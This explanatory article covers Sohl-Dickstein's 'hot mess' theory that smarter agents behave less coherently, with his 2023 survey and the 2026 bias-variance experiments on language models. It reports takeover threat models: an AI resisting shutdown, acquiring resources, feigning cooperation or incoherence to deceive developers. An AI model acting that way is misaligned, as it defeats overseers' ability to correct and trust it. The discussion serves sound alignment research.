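# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory of AI misalignment

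## Sohl-Dickstein's career and the argument he disputes

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein is a machine-learning researcher at the AI company Anthropic and a co-inventor of diffusion models, the method behind many image generators. In 2023 he proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, the hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Coherence means how well one can explain an agent's behaviour as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. The theory is relevant to misalignment, in which AI systems act in ways their makers or users did not intend. Many researchers fear that a very capable AI with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it relentlessly, with catastrophic results. If Sohl-Dickstein is right, advanced systems are more likely to fail erratically, causing harm that looks more like an industrial accident than a bid for power.

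### Career and research

Before graduate school, Sohl-Dickstein worked on camera data from NASA's Mars rovers. According to his biography from the machine-learning conference ICLR, he finished his PhD in 2012 at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, then went to Stanford and the Khan Academy before joining Google Brain. Google merged Brain into Google DeepMind in 2023. By August 2025, when he gave the talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, he had moved to Anthropic.

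His best-known paper dates from his Stanford years. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) borrowed an idea from statistical physics. They repeatedly added a little random noise to images until only static remained, then trained a neural network to undo each step. Running the learned reversal on fresh static produces a new image. The steps have to be small because the reverse of a small step has the same simple mathematical form as the step itself, so the network only has to estimate a few quantities, such as the reverse step's average and spread.

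At Google he worked on learned optimizers. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters (its internal numbers) during training, and people normally design it by hand. In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues replaced this rule with a small neural network, which they trained with about four thousand months of computing on Google's AI chips. It trained models faster than a standard optimizer, Adam with a tuned learning rate, on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half of them. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that the user must still tell VeLO beforehand how many steps the training will last.

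The difficulty of training learned optimizers led him to study how training depends on its settings. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), he repeatedly trained a tiny network while varying two settings, in most cases the learning rates, which control how far each step moves the parameters. Some runs converged and others diverged. The border between them was fractal in all six configurations he tried, with new detail at every magnification across more than ten orders of magnitude. Near that border, a tiny change in a setting can decide whether training works, and Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals*, notes that the best settings usually lie close to it. Later work, *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024), traced similar borders to simple ripples in the error that training tries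 to reduce.

He also helped organize BIG-bench, a large collaborative test of language models. Lee, Xiao, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that extremely wide networks train like simple linear models.

### Dynamical systems and untestable theories

Two ideas from this work recur in his writing about AI risk. One is that he sees trained networks as dynamical systems, meaning systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. Such a system need not be optimizing anything. A ball rolling into a valley can be described as minimizing something, because its height always falls. A cork circling in a whirlpool follows equally strict rules, but it keeps returning to the same places, so its motion can't be described that way.

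As a student, Sohl-Dickstein already described his methods, on his graduate-school page, as drawing on "statistical mechanics and dynamical systems". He applied the same view to AI in the 2023 essay that introduced his theory. There he disputes the common assumption that a model trained on a fixed objective must pursue one, and he gives two reasons. First, people use trained models in situations where the training objective no longer applies. A language model learned to predict text, for example, but almost nobody uses it for that. Second, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, there is usually no fixed objective even during training. The system often learns from data that an earlier version of itself produced. It also commonly consists of two networks, one choosing actions and the other scoring them, and each changes what the other has to learn.

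He reads evolution in the same way. Peacocks evolved tails that help one male outcompete another but leave the species worse off, even though biologists speak of evolution as maximizing fitness. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which later tested his theory on language models, starts from the related premise that such models are not optimizers until somebody trains them to be. A trained system could still have a stable goal, but that goal would need an explanation and could not be inferred just from the fact that the system was trained.

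The other habit is a distrust of theories that no experiment can refute, which Sohl-Dickstein attributes to his former field, computational neuroscience. He recalls that during his PhD the field was full of elegant theories of the brain by very clever people. Many of them contradicted each other, so a good number had to be wrong. But experimenters could record only a handful of neurons at a time, or only coarsely, so their data could not rule out any of the theories. With enough such experiments to choose from, anyone could find one that supported their theory. He thinks speculation about advanced AI is in much the same state.

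He holds sceptics of AI to this standard too. When a listener at his 2025 talk asked whether benchmarks were missing something important, he replied that anyone who cannot quantify the missing thing bears a high burden of proof. A weakness of this standard is that some dangers may appear only in systems more capable than any that exist, and experiments on today's systems could miss them.

### From human-level AI to disaster

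Sohl-Dickstein sets out the argument he disputes in four steps, which go roughly as follows:

1. By scaling up and otherwise improving AI models, researchers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Improvement will continue past that point, perhaps with the machines doing the work, and produce superintelligence: machines far more intelligent than any human or human institution.
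3. Superintelligent machines will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their makers program or train into them.
4. If that goal differs even slightly from human values, the result will be disastrous.

The last step sounds the least likely, and its defenders have put the most work into it. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), argue that a machine needs no malice to be dangerous. Whatever its goal, it will achieve less of that goal if somebody switches it off or rewrites the goal, and more if it has more money, computing power and influence. Almost any final goal therefore gives a capable planner reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. The stock example is an AI told by its owner, a paperclip company, to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI would see governments that might stop production as obstacles and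 land without factories as wasted.

Defenders of the argument say that good behaviour in testing would not show that a machine has the right goals, because a machine that understood its position would see that open disobedience leads to correction and would cooperate until it no longer had to. They also argue that human values are intricate and nobody has written them down in full, so a machine's goal would normally omit something important. They add that they do not have to predict which wrong goal the machine will have, since an enormous range of wrong goals leads to the same outcome.

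Sohl-Dickstein mostly accepts the early steps. In the 2025 talk he urged young scientists to plan for machines that could, within roughly two to five years, do their intellectual work. He also finds the later ideas individually plausible. But in the 2023 essay he objects that the whole scenario depends on a chain of untested assumptions, and he singles out an unstated one in step 3. A machine could be highly intelligent and still pursue conflicting aims, so step 3 also requires it to be supercoherent, his word for behaving far more coherently than any human or human institution.

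### Why many expect capable agents to be coherent

Defenders' oldest argument for the assumption is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 each time to swap for the one it prefers. It starts with C and $100. A trader offers it B for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1, and the agent accepts each offer. It now has C again, but only $97. After 33 rounds, it has made 99 trades, each of which it considered an improvement, and has C and $1. This trader could not exploit an agent whose preferences do not run in a circle.

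John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the idea of consistent preference to gambles in the 1940s. Their theorem rests on four assumptions about an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M and a gamble giving L with probability p and N otherwise.
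- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it still prefers L when both come mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble N.

From these they proved that one can assign every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, then summed). The numbers are fixed once we choose a zero and a unit, as on a temperature scale. Say we give $0 a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, then $40 has a utility of 0.5 for that agent.

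Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent defender of the four-step argument, combines these results to argue that an agent that breaks the assumptions will, in some situation, needlessly give up something it wants. A more intelligent agent should make fewer such mistakes, and one much more intelligent than us should make none that we could detect, so to us it would look like an agent maximizing expected utility. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), added that a machine able to modify itself would have a motive to repair its own inconsistencies, since they make it worse off by its own standards.

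There is also an argument from training, which needs no theorem. Developers want agents that can finish long projects. An agent that undoes its own earlier work earns less reward, so training will weaken whatever caused the reversal and strengthen whatever kept the work on course. Customers apply the same pressure when they choose between products. Humans were never selected this directly for sticking to a plan, so human inconsistency may be a poor guide to what AI systems will be like. I think this is the better of the two arguments because it describes a process that AI systems actually go through. It leaves open how far the resulting consistency extends beyond the tasks used in training.

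### Does coherence imply dangerous goals?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the utility theorem is compatible with almost any behaviour. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of what an agent does over its whole life, and 0 to every other history, the agent maximizes utility perfectly. This is true even of a robot that only twitches. The victim of the money pump also maximizes utility if we suppose that it values going round the circle of trades more than it values its $99. The theorem alone therefore does not imply that an agent will seize resources. To predict that, one must also assume that the agent's utility depends in a fairly simple way on the state of the world, and the prediction rests mostly on that assumption.

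The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the link between the theorem and the money pump in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), focusing on completeness. Someone might prefer a job in Paris at €60,000 to the same job at €59,000, but be unable to rank either against a job in Rome. If she swaps the better Paris job for Rome, and then Rome for the worse Paris job, she loses €1,000 for nothing. She can avoid this without completing her preferences by refusing any option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Nobody can then exploit her, even though her behaviour violates the theorem's assumptions.

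In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which Sohl-Dickstein recommends on this point, Katja Grace objects to the argument by distinguishing two senses of "goal-directed". Economic pressure may well favour systems that are goal-directed in the sense of getting jobs done, but those systems would not necessarily have the drive that the disaster requires, to remake the universe in the service of one aim.

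Defenders can accept much of this. They answer that the twitching robot worries nobody because it cannot do anything. They worry about systems that can run a company or design a drug, and an agent that reliably brings about such results, despite obstacles, is already steering the world towards particular outcomes. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied to Thornley's point in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by committing in advance to a way of filling them. Shah thought people might well build goal-directed AI for economic reasons, whether or not a theorem implied they would. The remaining dispute is mostly about the empirical question of whether AI systems' mistakes come to look like the steady pursuit of something as the systems become more capable.

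### Bias and variance

Statisticians can express that question in numbers. Two archers shoot four arrows each at a target, and we measure how many centimetres each arrow lands to the left (negative) or right (positive) of the centre. The first archer's arrows land at −11, −10, −9 and −10. The second's land at −12, +8, −8 and +12. The archers are about equally inaccurate, but the first consistently misses to the left, while the second's arrows scatter to both sides.

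The first archer's arrows average 10 cm to the left. That average miss is the bias, the part of the error that recurs every time. Around their average the arrows hardly spread at all. The second archer's arrows average out exactly at the centre, so the bias is zero and all the error is variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The two parts add up in the form that Hägele and colleagues use for AI models:

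error = bias² + variance

Here error is the average squared distance from the centre, and variance is the average squared distance from the average position of the archer's own shots. Error, the sum of squared bias and variance, is 100 + 0.5 = 100.5 for the first archer and 0 + 104 = 104 for the second. Adjusting the sight would remove nearly all of the first archer's error but none of the second's.

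In a footnote to his essay, Sohl-Dickstein restates the disagreement in terms of bias and variance. According to the four-step argument, when a superintelligent AI does something we do not want, bias will dominate because the AI is reliably pursuing some other goal. His hypothesis is that variance will dominate and the AI's unwanted actions will serve no consistent goal. However, a large bias does not always come from pursuing a goal. A bent sight produces one, and an AI model can repeat the same mistake because it learned a false fact. We would expect a large bias if an AI were pursuing the wrong goal, but finding one would not be enough to show that it was.

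## The 2023 essay and its survey of intelligence and coherence

Nobody can yet check whether a superintelligent AI's errors would be mostly variance, but Sohl-Dickstein could examine whether intelligence and coherence go together in things that already exist. His March 2023 essay explains why he doubted that they do, sums up his hypothesis as "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess", and reports the results of a small survey of scientists he knew.

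### Why intelligence might reduce coherence

His first reason is that humans, who seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, pursue conflicting goals, change those goals over time and sabotage themselves. He adds that smarter people do not obviously behave more consistently than others. These observations cast doubt on the unstated assumption in the four-step argument because they show that high intelligence does not guarantee coherence, though they do not show that intelligence lowers it.

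The second reason is the way language models fail. When the models of early 2023 did something unexpected, it was ill-conceived and almost never the pursuit of a clear goal in place of their instructions. A small change in the wording of the request or in the random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) could produce different behaviour. A model with a steady wrong goal should be less sensitive to such details. However, people mostly used these models to answer single requests, so there were few chances to observe a long-term goal.

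He also argues more generally that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Requiring everything a system does to serve one well-defined goal is a severe constraint, and he expects it to become harder to meet as the system grows more intelligent and therefore more complex. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the 2026 paper, gives the example of Google, which is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees but whose parts probably work together less well. How far this applies to AI depends on how strongly training pushes systems toward coherence.

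### Accidents and early warning

Sohl-Dickstein compares the risks from incoherent AI to industrial accidents and misinformation, and associates existential risk only with an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal. He also thinks incoherence is less likely to surprise people, because it would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent AI might seem cooperative until it turned on them.

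A forum writer named Jakub doubts this in *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*. He asks whether anyone watching the development of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, would have found it obviously incoherent throughout. He also points out that a very clever, supercoherent system could pretend to be a mess. This possibility doesn't refute the prediction about truly incoherent systems, but it means that erratic behaviour in testing would not prove that a system had no stable goal.

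Sohl-Dickstein did not conclude that incoherent AI would be safe, and he asked readers not to treat the essay as an argument against alignment work. Jakub reports that Sohl-Dickstein later said on Twitter that losing control of a collection of hot messes was worryingly plausible.

### How the survey worked

Neither intelligence nor coherence has an accepted objective measure. Sohl-Dickstein reasoned that the argument he was testing relies on these vague concepts anyway, so he might as well measure people's judgments of them. He recruited 14 scientists who had a PhD or were working towards one. All had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both.

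Four of the scientists each drew up a list of things to rank: well-known AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Together the lists contained 60 entities. The scientist who listed people was uncomfortable naming anyone as unusually stupid, so the real people ranged from roughly average intelligence upwards. That list also included fictional characters. Before any ranking began, Sohl-Dickstein told that scientist he would analyse the characters separately, because they may not show real-world correlations, and he left them out of the published results.

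Five raters sorted the entities by intelligence. He told them to judge capability and, as far as possible, to ignore how effectively an entity used it. One of these raters had also listed the organisms, so 14 people filled 15 roles. (Hägele and colleagues, who restate the survey in an appendix, give the number of subjects as 15.) Six other raters sorted the same entities by coherence. Hoping to reduce ambiguity, he put the coherence question to them in three ways at once:

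- How well can one explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to maximize a single fixed utility function?
- How well does its behaviour match a consistent set of goals?
- To what degree is it "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

For AI models, he asked the raters to consider how the model behaves when people use it and to disregard its training.

To limit bias, he did not tell the participants his hypothesis, and he used their lists so that he could not pick convenient examples. Each rater received the entities in a different random order. Nobody ranked both qualities, so nobody could adjust one ranking to fit a belief about how the two were related. He then averaged each entity's positions across the raters.

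### Results

Sohl-Dickstein plotted the rankings for three groups: living creatures (including people), human organizations and AI models. Within each group, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Jakub describes the correlation as strong for creatures and AI models and moderate for organizations.

Sohl-Dickstein put the groups on one chart and found that raters judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. He suggested that evolution might explain the gap, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if individuals use it to survive and reproduce. Organizations were also offset from individual people on the chart, and he wondered whether their internal rules help them direct many people towards one goal. If so, he thought, AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work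 together than to make single models more powerful.

These comparisons between groups are weak evidence. At least one rater placed every organization above every individual in intelligence because organizations consist of people. A reader of the published data noticed that only two of the five intelligence raters had put the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree. The same reader thought the data on humans alone gave the hypothesis little support. This matters because the theory concerns intelligence at and beyond the human level, and much of the trend among living creatures comes from comparing people with much simpler organisms.

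Raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the trend was still larger than the error bars on the averages. This is only partly reassuring, because an average can look fairly steady even when raters disagree strongly. Suppose six raters place an entity 5th, 10th, 20th, 30th, 35th and 50th, for an average of 25th. The standard error estimates how much that average would vary between groups of six similar raters. It is the spread of the rankings divided by the square root of the number of raters, which here is 16.7 / √6, or about 7 places. A small standard error also doesn't show whether the raters all interpreted the question in the same way.

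Sohl-Dickstein raised this concern too, writing that the disagreement should make readers suspicious of what the coherence question had measured. He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, because it collected the subjective judgments of a small group with similar backgrounds. Anthropic kept the caveat about subjectivity when it introduced the 2026 paper, describing smarter entities as "subjectively judged to behave less coherently". In the paper, Hägele and colleagues reversed the coherence ranks and labelled the result "error-incoherence", their name for the share of a model's error that is variance. The label does not fit the survey, because nobody asked the raters how much an entity's errors change from one attempt to the next.

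### What did the coherence question measure?

The raters may have scored simplicity instead of coherence. Sohl-Dickstein raised a similar possibility, writing that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand fewer of their actions because they are smarter, and that well-motivated actions look incoherent when we don't understand them.

One commenter on the essay extended the point by imagining an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty oak will not pull the lever, but a rat might learn to. The rat is better at getting what it needs, but the oak seems more coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does. Another commenter compared a person who runs the heater with the window open to a thermostat that does the same. We call the person disorganized, but not the thermostat, because only the person could have closed the window.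 On this account, a more intelligent agent looks messier partly because it has more options it could have used better.

The question's wording was a further problem. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that it combined two different notions. Asking about a single utility function suggests an agent that wants one specific thing, while asking about self-undermining behaviour concerns whether the agent's efforts cancel each other out. Someone with a demanding job, three hobbies and a large family has no single aim but may manage all of them well, whereas someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution has one clear aim and keeps defeating it. Only the second person is incoherent in a way that obviously limits what he can achieve. Sohl-Dickstein did not separate these two notions himself, but he suspected that raters were reading the question differently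 and proposed that later surveys vary the wording to see whether the trend changed.

He did not discuss a third problem, which another commenter raised about the organizations. People asked to list institutions will mostly think of notable ones, and an organization can become notable by being intelligent, by being coherent or by being some of both. That alone can produce a negative correlation. Score organizations from 1 to 3 on each quality, and suppose all nine combinations are equally common, so that the two qualities are unrelated. Now keep only the organizations whose scores add up to at least 4:

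| Intelligence | Coherence scores that remain | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

Among the organizations that remain, the smarter ones are less coherent, although no such relationship exists among organizations in general. The commenter did not think this explained the result for animals and plants. It could have affected the results for people and AI models, since Sohl-Dickstein had asked for well-known examples of both. Finding entities in other systematic ways, as he suggested for follow-up studies, might reduce the problem.

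Sohl-Dickstein also suggested ways to improve the pilot. Raters could compare two entities at a time, on questions such as whether an ostrich is smarter than an ant, and researchers could turn the answers into scores like chess ratings. Better still, researchers could replace opinions with measurements. For intelligence, he suggested model size or training compute for AI models, IQ for people, and encephalization quotient (brain size relative to that expected for the animal's body size) for other animals.

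Coherence was harder to measure, and Sohl-Dickstein thought that finding good measures of it would be a major research contribution. For an animal or an organization, one might estimate how much of a scarce resource, such as food or money, goes to activities that do not serve its survival, reproduction or mission. Even this requires awkward decisions, such as whether play serves survival. For an AI model, one could test how much its performance changes with small changes to the task or the random seed. Hägele and colleagues later took up this last idea in their bias-variance experiments.

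### Does a powerful agent need to be coherent to be dangerous?

Even if the survey's trend is real, it may not support the conclusion Sohl-Dickstein drew from it. The best-known objection of this kind is a parody by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* treats as a sufficient refutation of the essay. Gwern rewrites the essay from the viewpoint of an amoeba, which finds that humans are much less coherent than microbes and concludes that humans are unlikely to threaten amoebas through superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal. Yet people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without noticing. Gwern adds that the US Congress, which the raters put near the bottom for coherence, still passes laws that bind the essay's readers.

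Gwern's parody is not entirely fair. It attributes to Sohl-Dickstein a premise he never asserted, that only a more coherent agent can harm a weaker one. He expected incoherent AI to cause accidents. But the parody does weaken his claim about how large those accidents would be. The amoebas die by accident, and how many die depends on how powerful humans are. An accident caused by a system far more powerful than a factory need not resemble an industrial accident.

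Other critics reached a similar conclusion by asking what an agent can bring about. Lauro Langosco, whom Jakub quotes with approval, proposes asking how much a system influences its environment. Humans may be a mess, he says, but they build helicopters and roads, which would hardly ever arise by chance. Jakub imagines giving Congress, or a randomly chosen person, the power to achieve almost anything. He expects either would still pursue useful intermediate goals, which in the four-step argument include acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. If so, the argument requires an AI to be somewhat coherent but not supercoherent.

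Another commenter tried to repair the original argument by replacing "intelligence" with "general competence", which he defined as an agent's intelligence multiplied by its coherence. He argued that training and competition between products both select for competence in this sense.

Sohl-Dickstein had conceded much of this in the essay. He wrote that the capability an entity brings to bear on an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently:

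effective capability = total capability × coherent fraction

An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 0.8 of it coherently has an effective capability of 10 × 0.8 = 8. A second agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 0.3 of it coherently has an effective capability of 100 × 0.3 = 30, nearly four times as high. Its coherent fraction would have to fall to 0.08 to match the first agent's effective capability. Incoherence therefore reduces the danger from goal-directed AI only if coherence falls fast enough to offset the growth in capability, and Gwern complains that nobody has shown how fast it falls. The survey can't be used to estimate this rate because it produced only rankings, which show that one entity is more intelligent than another but not whether it is twice or a hundred times as intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein answered that researchers can and should measure effective capability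 by experiment.

The formula also leaves out the harm that incoherent capability could cause. The second agent has 70 units of capability that serve no consistent objective, compared with 2 for the first, so its accidents could be far worse if that capability goes into actions that affect the world. But the formula also understates how much some plans depend on consistency. An AI that meant to deceive its developers for years would have to keep up the pretence in every test, and a few lapses could expose it, however capable it was otherwise. Incoherence could give people a real advantage against that kind of plan, while doing little to limit the damage from ordinary mistakes.

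Sohl-Dickstein also accepted that the trend might reverse. Sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and use their intelligence to become more coherent, as people may do when they found organizations with a mission. He proposed that if intelligence and coherence start to rise together, we should take it as a warning sign and worry more about AI that competently pursues the wrong goal. Watching for this sign would require a measure of coherence that is better than the survey's and that an AI could not fool by acting erratically on purpose. The sign might also appear late. One commenter who expects such a reversal thinks it will begin well above average human intelligence, and admits that no experiment possible in 2023 could have tested that belief.

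## Measuring inconsistent errors in language models

In summer 2025, Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues in an Anthropic fellowship programme took up his idea of testing how much a model's performance changes between repeats. They gave the same model the same task many times and measured how much of its error recurred. Their paper, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al.), came out in January 2026 and appeared at ICLR that year.

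### How the measure works

Researchers usually split error into bias and variance by training many networks on the same problem and comparing them. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model fixed. They varied the random choices it makes while answering and, in the multiple-choice tests, the worked examples in its prompt. They then split the model's error into squared bias and variance, as with the archers, and defined:

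error-incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, they add up the variance over all the questions and divide by the summed error.

A simple example is a yes/no question scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that the target is always 1. A model that is right 60% of the time on a question has an average score of 0.6. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The table compares this model with two other imaginary models.

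| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time on every question | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Always wrong on the same 40% of questions, always right on the rest | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The 90% model makes a quarter as many mistakes as the 60% model but has higher error-incoherence, so the measure can rise while total error falls.

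In this yes/no case, if p is the chance of a right answer, the error is (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence of a single question, which is the ratio of variance to error, is p. For a whole set of questions, it is the chance that rerunning the question behind a randomly chosen wrong answer gives a right one.

For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main results use a different formula, based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, averaged over the runs. To split this error into bias and variance, Hägele and colleagues combine the runs into one typical answer by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each option and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The bias term is the KL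 divergence from the right answer to this typical answer, and the variance is the average KL divergence from the typical answer to the individual runs.

Suppose a model chooses between two options and gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.4 in the next. Its average error is 0.51. The typical answer gives the right option 0.71, so the bias term is −ln 0.71 = 0.34. The variance is the remaining 0.17, and error-incoherence is 0.17/0.51, or about 0.33. Hägele and colleagues also ran a squared-error version and reported similar trends.

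### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks came from four existing tests: GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing faults in real software) and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. Each model answered every question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. For SWE-bench, they applied the yes/no arithmetic above to each automated check of the repaired code.

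They then sorted the questions into equal groups by the model's average reasoning length or number of actions. Error-incoherence rose with length for all the models and tasks. The rise was nearly the same for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two answers in almost every run, but they chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data.

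This result does not follow just from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, although one commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called it trivial for that reason and because nobody would expect a wrong goal to grow stronger with difficulty. A hard question can easily produce the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias. In the table above, the 60% model makes more mistakes than the 90% model but has lower error-incoherence. Bias and variance both grew with reasoning length in the experiments, and variance grew faster.

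Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could still explain the pattern. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split each task's runs by number of actions.

Another critic doubts that this settles the matter. A short argument may justify only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can make several look plausible. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. The critic accepts that length and variation are correlated and disputes only what this shows about the models. The paper offers no tested explanation for the correlation.

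Another of its experiments also suggests that length itself does not cause incoherence. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may be a sign that the model has gone wrong, whereas a larger budget may give it room to find and correct mistakes. Even if length is not the cause, the correlation is useful to someone supervising an AI system, because a long run suggests that another attempt might end differently.

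### Does error-incoherence grow with model size?

The hot mess theory is about intelligence, so it depends more on how errors change as models become more capable. Hägele and colleagues used size as an imperfect measure of capability and compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. Larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. On easy questions, their variance shrank faster than their bias, so error-incoherence fell. On the hardest questions, variance shrank more slowly, and error-incoherence stayed flat or rose, although the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence also rose with size on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

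The abstract gives more prominence to the rises, saying that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM, who wrote *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* in February 2026, calls this selective. He points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth, and he regards the rises in Qwen3 as noise. He first wrote that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, but after a commenter, David Johnston, objected, he changed this to say it stayed the same or increased in most of them.

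Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. By his count, two of three settings show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence, and the third is mixed. But one of the two is his 2023 survey, which did not measure errors, and the other is an experiment with very small networks. Only the mixed setting measures the errors of actual language models. His more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed task, fits the evidence better.

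The formula may partly explain even the mixed result. In the Qwen3 experiments, each run produced a single letter rather than a set of probabilities. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that for such answers, the KL formula makes the error roughly proportional to the share of answers that are wrong, and the variance roughly proportional to the share that differ from the most common answer. If the most common answer is right, these shares are identical, so error-incoherence is about 1. A model that is right 99% of the time therefore scores about the same as one that is right 40% of the time and splits its other answers evenly between two wrong options.

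A larger model may therefore seem less coherent simply because its most common answer is right more often. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest, but four alternative measures all fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This discrepancy is a serious objection to the claim about size. It matters less for the claim about length, because the leading models gave probabilities on the multiple-choice tests and SWE-bench used squared error.

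The fall on easy questions may also be partly artificial, because the formulas assume that the official answers are always correct. If an official answer is wrong, the formulas count a strong model's consistently correct answers to that question as bias. As models make fewer real mistakes, these false ones make up more of the total.

### Imitating an optimizer

To study goal pursuit more directly, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a simple optimizer. The optimizer took short downhill steps of fixed length toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. The bowl curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which made the way down harder to follow. The researchers recorded 20,000 of the optimizer's paths and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each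 step as numbers written digit by digit. They then ran each network on its own for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster with size than their variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Unusually, the variance in this test comes from the different starting points, because the networks always chose the most probable next digit and two runs from the same point would be identical.

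RobertM objected that the small networks' bias reflected a lack of ability, not a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein said he did not understand this distinction between ability and propensity. Johnston thought RobertM had missed the main result, which was that if bias falls faster than variance, that is some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching targets in general. But every training path led to the correct lowest point, so the networks had no opportunity to learn a different goal. The experiment shows that small errors can spoil a long pursuit of the right goal, but not how easily a capable system would acquire a wrong one.

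Combining several attempts reduces this kind of error. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the squared-error bias unchanged. For example, if the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.04 and error-incoherence to 0.5, and averaging 16 cuts the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 0.2.

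An AI that acts in the world often can't average the results of repeated attempts, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone and tried again. But Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to have a similar effect. If developers build in such checks, the remaining errors will be more consistent.

### Are optimizers especially hard to build?

Hägele and colleagues suggest two reasons why capable models might fail inconsistently. The first develops Sohl-Dickstein's view of networks as dynamical systems. Among all possible dynamical systems, they write, those that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero", which means that a system drawn at random would have no chance of being one. In the blog post accompanying the paper, they add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of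 dimensions in which the system can move.

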